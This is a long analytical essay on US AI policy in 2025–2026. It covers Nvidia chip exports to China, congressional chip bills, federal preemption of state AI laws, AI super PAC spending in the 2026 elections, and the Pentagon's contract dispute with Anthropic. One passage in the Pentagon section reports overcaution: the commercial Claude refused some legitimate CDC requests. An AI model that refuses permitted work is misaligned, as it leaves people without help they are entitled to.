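Huang's main argument is that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and pushes them to improve, while sales keep China dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that sales would themselves boost China's chip industry. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about half. Huang can cite Huawei's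 growth as proof that export restrictions help it. But some of that growth came while Washington was allowing H200 sales and Beijing was limiting purchases, so permission to sell did not create the dependence he predicted.

The speed of AI progress explains only part of this sequence. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model, R1, in January 2025, which probably made officials more worried about the H20. But the later decisions followed trade talks and meetings with Huang more closely than they followed any new model. The 2018 law already gave the executive branch control over chip exports, which let Trump change course repeatedly within nine months.

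### The GAIN AI Act

Meanwhile, Congress was trying to settle part of the question by law. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Its supporters put it in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Legislators often attach other measures to this bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades.

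Large companies lobbied on both sides. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large numbers of Nvidia chips and would have had priority in buying them, publicly supported the act, according to investingLive's *White House wants Congress to oppose export-restrictions targeting Nvidia chips to China* (2025). So did AI safety advocates and legislators who favor a hard line on China. Nvidia replied that the act was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, wrote to the leaders of both parties in September expressing "serious concerns".

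The White House also opposed the act. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans in September to drop it. The administration wanted American chips to dominate foreign markets and worried that the act would conflict with its recent agreements on chip sales to China. The Senate still passed its defense bill, which included the act, by 77 votes to 20 in October. In November the White House office that handles relations with Congress joined the effort against the act, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put the act's chances at "slim to none".

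In early December congressional leaders left the act out of the final bill. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* links the omission to Huang's meeting with Trump. The meeting probably wasn't decisive, because it took place two weeks after the Axios report and more than two months after Sacks began his campaign. Lawfare attributes the outcome to lobbying by both the White House and Nvidia. It is hard to tell how much of the White House's opposition came from Nvidia's influence, since the administration had its own reason to keep chips available, as a bargaining tool.

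The GAIN AI Act failed in Congress partly because of the executive branch. Nvidia had lobbied legislators, and it had an ally in the White House that could press Republicans to protect the president's freedom of action. A company with the president's support may need to persuade far fewer legislators.

Opponents of chip sales tried again on December 4, the day after Huang's visit, when six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act. The bill would have frozen the limits for at least 30 months. Trump announced the H200 decision four days later.

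### The bills of 2026

| Bill | What it would do | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority for advanced chips | Left out of the defense bill in December 2025 |
| SAFE Chips Act | Refuse licences for chips more powerful than those already allowed, for at least 30 months | Not enacted |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban the most advanced chips; give Congress 30 days' notice of licences for other advanced chips | Under negotiation for the new defense bill |
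| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track the location of advanced chips abroad | Under negotiation for the new defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Under negotiation for the new defense bill |

Banks introduced the Senate version of AI OVERWATCH on April 30, 2026, with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, as his main partner. In July he announced that it was included in the Senate's next defense bill. He presented it as a way to write Trump's own limits into law, which made it easier for Republicans to support. The same package of amendments included the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report that the senator reposted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three bills.

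Three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to House Republican leaders in support of the bills. Semafor, which obtained the letter, noted that the White House opposed them. Much of the technology industry did too. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, asked Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to pass the defense bill without the chip provisions, and warned of harm to the American chip industry.

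Nvidia and AMD again turned to the executive branch, asking the White House and senior Commerce officials to get the provisions removed or softened, according to a September Politico report cited by Mills. Huang was expected at the White House on September 29 for a meeting with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose support the companies would need. This approach had worked the year before, but it became much harder to use in November.

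### The controversy over Huang

On October 29, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship with Huang. Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China. Huang has acknowledged an affair but testified that he did not believe the woman was a spy. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

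Huang resigned on November 12. Lau and colleagues write that the board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed directors to take him back. Huang denies that the president pressured the board. Trump told CNBC that the directors were easy to convince once Nvidia's share price began to fall.

The *Times* reported that Commerce had approved roughly two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, and that some of these companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to military suppliers. It also reported that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. That sequence might mean that Nvidia influenced the investigation, but does not prove that it did. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the Justice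 Department is still conducting a criminal investigation.

After the story became public, the Commerce Department tightened several controls within weeks, responding faster than it had to a year of bills in Congress. On November 16 it issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later it put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which bars listed companies from buying controlled technology without a licence. Nvidia promised to hire a chief compliance officer and to require customers to use tracking software.

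Huang testified to House committee leaders for nearly 12 hours on December 1. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness" about national security, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Both statements could be true, because customers can break the law even if Nvidia obeys it. Investigators will want to know what Nvidia knew about those customers. The Justice and Commerce departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. Huang testified that,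 to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips.

### Where the defense bill stands

As of December 3, 2026, congressional negotiators were still working on the final text. The full House had passed its version by mid-October, but the Senate's was still a committee bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Senate Democrats had blocked debate in July because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. Once negotiators agree on a text, both chambers have to pass it before it goes to Trump.

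The chip provisions have become stricter. In July the Senate's AI OVERWATCH text would have banned sales of the most advanced chips for 18 months, down from two years. By November legislators were circulating a version that would ban these sales permanently and also stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely. Speaker Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said they supported adding chip restrictions to the bill. Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

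Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January, so Republican leaders who want to write the restrictions themselves also have to finish before then. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65%. He supports tighter rules, so his estimate may be optimistic. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump would have to sign because he wants the military spending. But negotiators can still weaken or drop a provision before it reaches him, as they dropped the GAIN AI Act last year.

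### Money or access

Nvidia did not win by outspending its opponents on lobbying. It disclosed about $640,000 in lobbying spending in 2024 and several million dollars in 2025, which is small for a company of its size. Amazon and Microsoft each report around $10 million a year or more, and the GAIN AI Act failed even with their support. The comparison is rough because their totals cover many subjects.

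The reports also leave out Huang's conversations with the president. Huang told the House committees that he had regularly deleted messages, including his exchanges with Trump, but promised to keep future ones. Investigators may never learn exactly what he asked for or offered.

Nvidia also reportedly gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom. Huang testified that the White House had asked for the money and that he considered it an honor to contribute. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the gift came months before the H200 approval. Nobody has produced evidence that the gift bought the approval. It may have improved Huang's relationship with Trump, though several other things Huang did that year may have done so too.

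The best-documented payment was the government's share of revenue. Trump described haggling over it, and he made it a condition of the licences. But this was money for the Treasury from the licensed sales, and an advocacy group or private donor has no such sales to share.

Huang also had access because Nvidia was important. China wanted Nvidia's chips, which made them useful in trade talks, and a fall in the company's share price could worry Trump, who follows the stock market. When Huang resigned, Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days, and Trump intervened to bring him back. The Business Times concludes that chip policy under Trump depended largely on his personal relationships with a few chief executives. This slightly overstates the role of those relationships, because AMD received the same terms as Nvidia and officials had their own trade reasons for allowing sales.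 Still, the public record points much more to access than to purchased influence, and a large donation alone would probably not have produced the same result.

Opponents of the sales had little comparable access to Trump, but they had allies in Congress, where a committee chairman could release licence files and legislators could question Huang under oath. If the chip provisions survive the negotiations, Congress will have limited the president's power over these exports about a year after he allowed H200 sales to China.

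## State AI laws: Congress, an executive order and the 2026 elections

Congress declined twice in 2025 to stop the states from regulating AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters of the moratorium, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it once they knew they would lose. In December congressional leaders left preemption of state AI laws out of the annual defense bill. Trump then tried an executive order, which changed little in its first year. AI investors, executives and safety advocates put more than $100 million into the 2026 elections, hoping to influence the Congress that takes office in January 2027.

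### The order of December 2025

An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so Trump used Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, to turn existing federal powers against the states. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose whatever money they had left from a $42.5 billion federal broadband program after paying to build networks. Other agencies had to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.

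A state that lost broadband money could argue that the Commerce Department had no right to add a condition about AI, because Congress created the program and set its terms. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, and that the attorneys general of 22 other states and the District of Columbia objected to federal preemption.

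Trump also acknowledged in the order that he needed Congress. He asked two advisers to draft a statute that would preempt state AI laws, but told them to exempt state rules on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, but Congress has not passed it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had 90 days to explain when its own statute overrides state AI laws, but took 202 days to publish a proposal. The FTC (2026) focused on a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that disadvantage people by race, sex or similar traits. It argued, roughly, that complying with such a law may require a company to adjust its model's answers, and that doing so without telling users deceives them, because they expect the answers they asked for. It concluded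 that the federal ban on deception overrides a state law that requires deception.

The claim that a company has to deceive anyone is weak, because a company could tell users about the adjustment and obey both laws. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that companies do not break federal law by complying with state AI laws. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, also objected on First Amendment grounds, because the commission would be judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. In any case, a policy statement announces how an agency plans to enforce its statute, and judges do not have to accept the agency's reading. The statement was still a proposal in late November 2026.

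### Colorado's law and the other states

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, was the broadest state AI law at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it, and on April 24, 2026 the Justice Department joined the suit, the administration's first move in court against a state AI law. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies discriminate to even out results between groups and by letting them discriminate to promote diversity.

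No judge ruled on that argument. xAI, the department and Weiser jointly asked for a pause because legislators might replace the law, and a magistrate judge granted the request within days. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many of the original safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

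The suit may have hurried Colorado's legislators, but they had doubts of their own. They had already postponed the act in August 2025, months before Trump's order, and they passed the statute that replaced it. As of late November, apparently no court ruling had displaced a state law as a result of the task force's work or the FTC's theory.

Other states kept legislating. Later in December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. By June 2026, Illinois had joined California and New York in passing frontier safety laws.

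Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to lighter penalties and weaker reporting duties, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The changes brought the act closer to California's law, which the large developers already had to follow. The industry therefore got a milder law through the governor's negotiations with legislators, while Trump's order did not stop the law from passing. The executive branch tried to take this decision away from legislatures but failed, so preemption still required Congress.

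### Two networks of donors

A group of AI investors and executives began preparing for that before Trump signed the order. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by more than $100 million. The group wanted a single set of light national rules for AI, and Fortune (2025) noted that its position matched that of Trump's adviser David Sacks. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group's biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them.

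The network's Think Big arm spends on Democrats, and its American Mission arm spends on Republicans. A related nonprofit runs issue ads without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS (2026).

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. It favors stricter safeguards and has fought attempts to preempt state laws. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic disclosed a $20 million gift in early 2026. Scripps News later reported that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million the group had raised. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also gave $1 million of his own money.

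According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), Anthropic barred Public First from using the company's money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because if Public First would have paid for public education anyway, Anthropic's gift allowed it to spend more of its other money on candidates.

The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Leading the Future supported the final version of the RAISE Act, and Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive federal rules. They differ mainly over how strict federal rules should be and whether states may go further. Both have commercial interests, since the donors include competing AI companies or people with stakes in them.

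| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, whose gifts could not go to elections |
| Total spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on general-election races by October 26 | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

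The totals and results come from NDTV Profit. Tech Influence Watch, a project that tracks federal election records, found only $79 million of AI super PAC spending in House and Senate races. The networks' own totals probably also include state races and general advertising.

Most of the money went to primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending, of which $21.3 million concerned one candidate in Manhattan. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent some more late in the campaign and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

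Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger about data centers and jobs, which made AI money an embarrassment to candidates. Polls support that explanation, with two-thirds of voters saying by Election Day that AI would do society more harm than good. But primaries also made sense for a group that wanted to influence AI policy, because far fewer people vote in them and the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress in a district that always elects the same party.

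### Why a win rate is a poor measure

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races. But a group that picks 48 candidates who each already have an 85% chance of winning should expect about 41 winners even if its money has no effect. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win. Public First's candidates won 59% of their races, which might mean that its money was less effective or that it backed candidates who were less likely to win.

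Tech Influence Watch also marks whether the industry achieved its goal in each race. On Citation Needed's *Elections* page, this generally means a candidate the industry supported won or one it opposed lost. These marks record only outcomes, so they cannot show how a race would have gone without the money.

The influence of election spending on AI decisions is roughly the product of three numbers: how much the spending raises a candidate's chance of winning, how differently that candidate would act on AI from the likely alternative, and how likely one member is to settle a decision. If any of these is close to zero, so is the influence. In a safe seat, the first number is small no matter how much is spent.

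The second number is hard to know in advance. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became Florida's governor-elect, and he then supported state AI regulation that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main Democratic beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, echoed his backers more closely by stressing American competitiveness, though he may have held that view already.

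The calculation leaves out fear, which could make the money more effective than the election results suggest. Kovacevich thinks super PACs spend partly to signal to other politicians. A legislator who sees a colleague face an $8 million attack may decide not to write an AI bill, and that decision wouldn't appear in any election record. The crypto industry offers a precedent. CNBC reports that its super PAC, Fairshake, put $200 million into the 2024 elections, and Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to currencies like the dollar. But Trump wanted that law too, so the election money doesn't fully explain why it passed.

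Politicians who favor regulating AI did not seem afraid of pro-AI spending in 2026. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws, ran for the House and won with Public First's help. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who now works for a progressive group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on AI more than pro-AI spending. Jacquez wants stricter rules, but the results in competitive races support his prediction.

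### New York's 12th district

The two networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, a state legislator who helped write the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other groups that favor AI safety brought total spending for him to nearly $19 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

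Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who led 39.1% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted. Leading the Future could claim the victory, but Lasher had been the favorite. Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported him with $10 million.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race. The ads let him run as the candidate AI billionaires wanted to defeat. But the $19 million on his side and ordinary campaigning would also have made him better known, so his rise in the polls does not prove the attacks backfired.

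The result mattered less for AI policy than the amount spent would suggest. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on new data centers, and promised on election night to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. Even if Leading the Future's $8 million decided the race, it replaced one supporter of AI regulation with another. Public First's $15 million also had little to gain for its donors. Electing Bores, a leading author of the RAISE Act, instead of a co-sponsor might affect how hard the winner works on AI but probably not how he votes.

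Leading the Future also lost donor support after the race. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not donate again. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### South Carolina

Among competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most on supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her behalf in the final weeks of the campaign, as her seat began to look vulnerable (NDTV Profit counts $4.1 million). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made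 Big Tech a foil*).

Two candidates American Mission supported, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost after the group spent more than $500,000 on each, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI companies, spent more than $1 million opposing Flint.

Republicans lost across the country that night, and a few million dollars would rarely overcome a national swing of that size, so these losses do not prove that the money was useless. The swing also limits how much credit Public First can claim. Carson called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but most of the new Democratic members won without his group's help. The best case for its influence is probably an earlier race. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who helps lead the House Democrats'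 commission on AI, narrowly survived a primary in March after a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million supporting her. That money could have made the difference, and she will have a say in how her party writes AI bills.

In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their choice. The same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports. In June, Rogelberg had cited a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. The exit poll and the earlier survey asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show exactly how much opinion moved.

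### What the new majorities can do to the executive

From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. These majorities give them several ways to influence what the president and his agencies decide about AI.

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and testimony without the president's consent. Democrats plan to investigate chip exports, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and federal agencies' surveillance tools, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has suggested that there will be many subpoenas. Companies usually comply eventually, but officials can resist for much longer by claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in 2019, and he did not testify until 2021.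 A similar dispute over AI could last until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

Congress can use an appropriations bill to forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity. It could, for instance, bar the Justice Department from funding the AI Litigation Task Force. The president has to sign the bill, but he also needs one to keep the government open, which would give Democrats some leverage. They would still need Republican votes in the Senate, where most spending bills need 60 votes to advance.

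With a simple majority, Democrats can reject any nominee to a cabinet post, an ambassadorship or a seat on the FTC. They could ask a nominee for commerce secretary to promise a stricter export policy before they vote to confirm. But the president can fill many posts with acting officials for months, and White House advisers on AI usually don't need confirmation.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to persuade at least four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A Democratic majority therefore could not, on its own, repeal an executive order, cancel an export licence or order the president to negotiate with China.

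Democrats also disagree about whether to create a new committee for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, whom they expect to elect speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee, but some incoming chairmen oppose it because it would take work from their own committees. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

The election may do more to protect state AI laws than to change federal ones. Democrats gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and won attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Governors can sign new AI laws, and state attorneys general can enforce them and defend them in court against the Justice Department.

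### The FRONTIER Act

A House bill on frontier models is an early sign of how the election affected federal policy. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June 2026 discussion draft, which would preempt state laws for three years. They then split it into smaller bills to avoid sending it through as many as eight committees at once, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

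Obernolte introduced the safety part, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, plan for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors, with duties that vary by developer size. In return, states could not impose new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children and apply general laws, such as those on consumer privacy. As of mid-September the bill had not received a hearing, and Obernolte hoped for one in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

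On November 19, about two weeks after the election, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would set a minimum and override only weaker state laws. If the federal rule gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within three days but could not allow 30. Under the July text, states could not have added either rule. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new AI models. Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes.

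The timing suggests that the election mattered, because Trahan no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. But Democrats had already objected to the original draft before the election. In June the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, and several consumer groups had also criticized it.

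The super PACs are even harder to credit, because Public First's ten winners are a small share of at least 259 House Democrats and 56 senators, and some of the ten are Republicans. The winners might still shape the details, because Wiener and Rutinel know state AI law unusually well and colleagues often defer to a member who understands a technical subject.

Trahan's bill could also pass the House and stall in the Senate. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes there. The 60-vote requirement helps his group block strict federal rules but also makes preemption harder to pass. While Congress is deadlocked, the state laws remain in force, which is closer to what Public First wants.

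### Sixteen months

Election spending takes time to put someone in Congress who can vote. Leading the Future's donors waited more than 16 months from the network's launch to the first day of the Congress they had tried to influence.

| Date | Event | Days after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Fortune reports the launch of Leading the Future | 0 |
| December 8, 2025 | Trump announces that he will allow H200 sales to China | 104 |
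| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs the order against state AI laws | 107 |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs the order on testing frontier models | 280 |
| June 23, 2026 | Bores loses his primary | 301 |
| November 3, 2026 | General election | 434 |
| January 3, 2027 | New Congress begins | 495 |

In the same period the administration restricted exports of particular AI models, fought with Anthropic over military use and negotiated with China. If the length of the coding tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows about 16-fold in 495 days. Members who take office in January will therefore deal with models far more capable than those donors had in mind in August 2025, and with executive decisions that companies have already adapted to.

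The delay depends partly on when a donor gives. Someone who gave in October 2026 waited only three months for the winners to take office, though most of the important primaries were over by October. Candidates can also change their positions during a campaign, and sitting legislators may respond to the threat of spending long before anyone votes. Once elected, a House member serves for two years and a senator for six, which matters a great deal if important AI decisions are still to come in 2028 or 2030.

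The donors who wanted lighter regulation got their first large federal response from Trump, who issued his executive order less than four months after their congressional super PAC launched and eleven months before the general election. The super PAC was probably not the reason for the order, since Sacks already favored the same policy. Tech billionaires had separately spent far more courting Trump, according to NDTV Profit. Even with the president's support, the donors did not get preemption of state AI laws, and the next Congress looks less likely to pass the version they want than the Congress that refused it in 2025.

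## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon does not need a new law to decide how it will use an AI model, because it can write the terms into a contract. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic about two of those terms. Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts, and by late November it had won in one and lost in the other.

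### How a contract became the rule

Much of the correspondence became public through the lawsuits, and Judge Rita Lin recounts it in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

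That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He gave speed as a reason, writing that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not reliably act as their developers intend. The memorandum needed no public comment or vote in Congress.

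### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his case in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers. No staff of analysts could read all of these records, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person. Amodei also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

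Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Voters can hold a president responsible for how the military fights, but not a company's executives. The Pentagon also had a practical worry. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Government lawyers also cited a 2025 episode in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, and the agency was not using Claude Gov, but the episode shows that a developer's restrictions can interfere with legitimate work.

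"All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government can change what is lawful. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. But Anthropic's solution would have let one company fill the gaps in the law, and only for its own model. With a statute, elected legislators would set the limits for every supplier.

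### What rival companies signed

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard but said the contract reflected its opposition to mass domestic surveillance and to autonomous weapons without human responsibility. OpenAI kept control of its safety software and planned to run its models only in the cloud, which makes them harder to build into a weapon. After criticism, it added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. xAI had accepted the same standard a few days earlier. Google reportedly accepted it in April, in a contract that discouraged the same two uses but gave the company no veto.

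In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He later apologized for the memo's tone. On paper, the companies' positions were fairly close. The main difference was that OpenAI's limits largely followed existing law and Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that would stay in place if either changed.

Anthropic had some bargaining power. The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* reported in March, citing Bloomberg, that Claude was the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud. That advantage shrank once competitors agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

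### From ultimatum to designation

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

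Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Trump had not signed an executive order, but agencies obeyed his post as if he had. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic.

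Hegseth then signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on two statutes. Anthropic received it on March 4, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, announced on March 5 that the company would sue.

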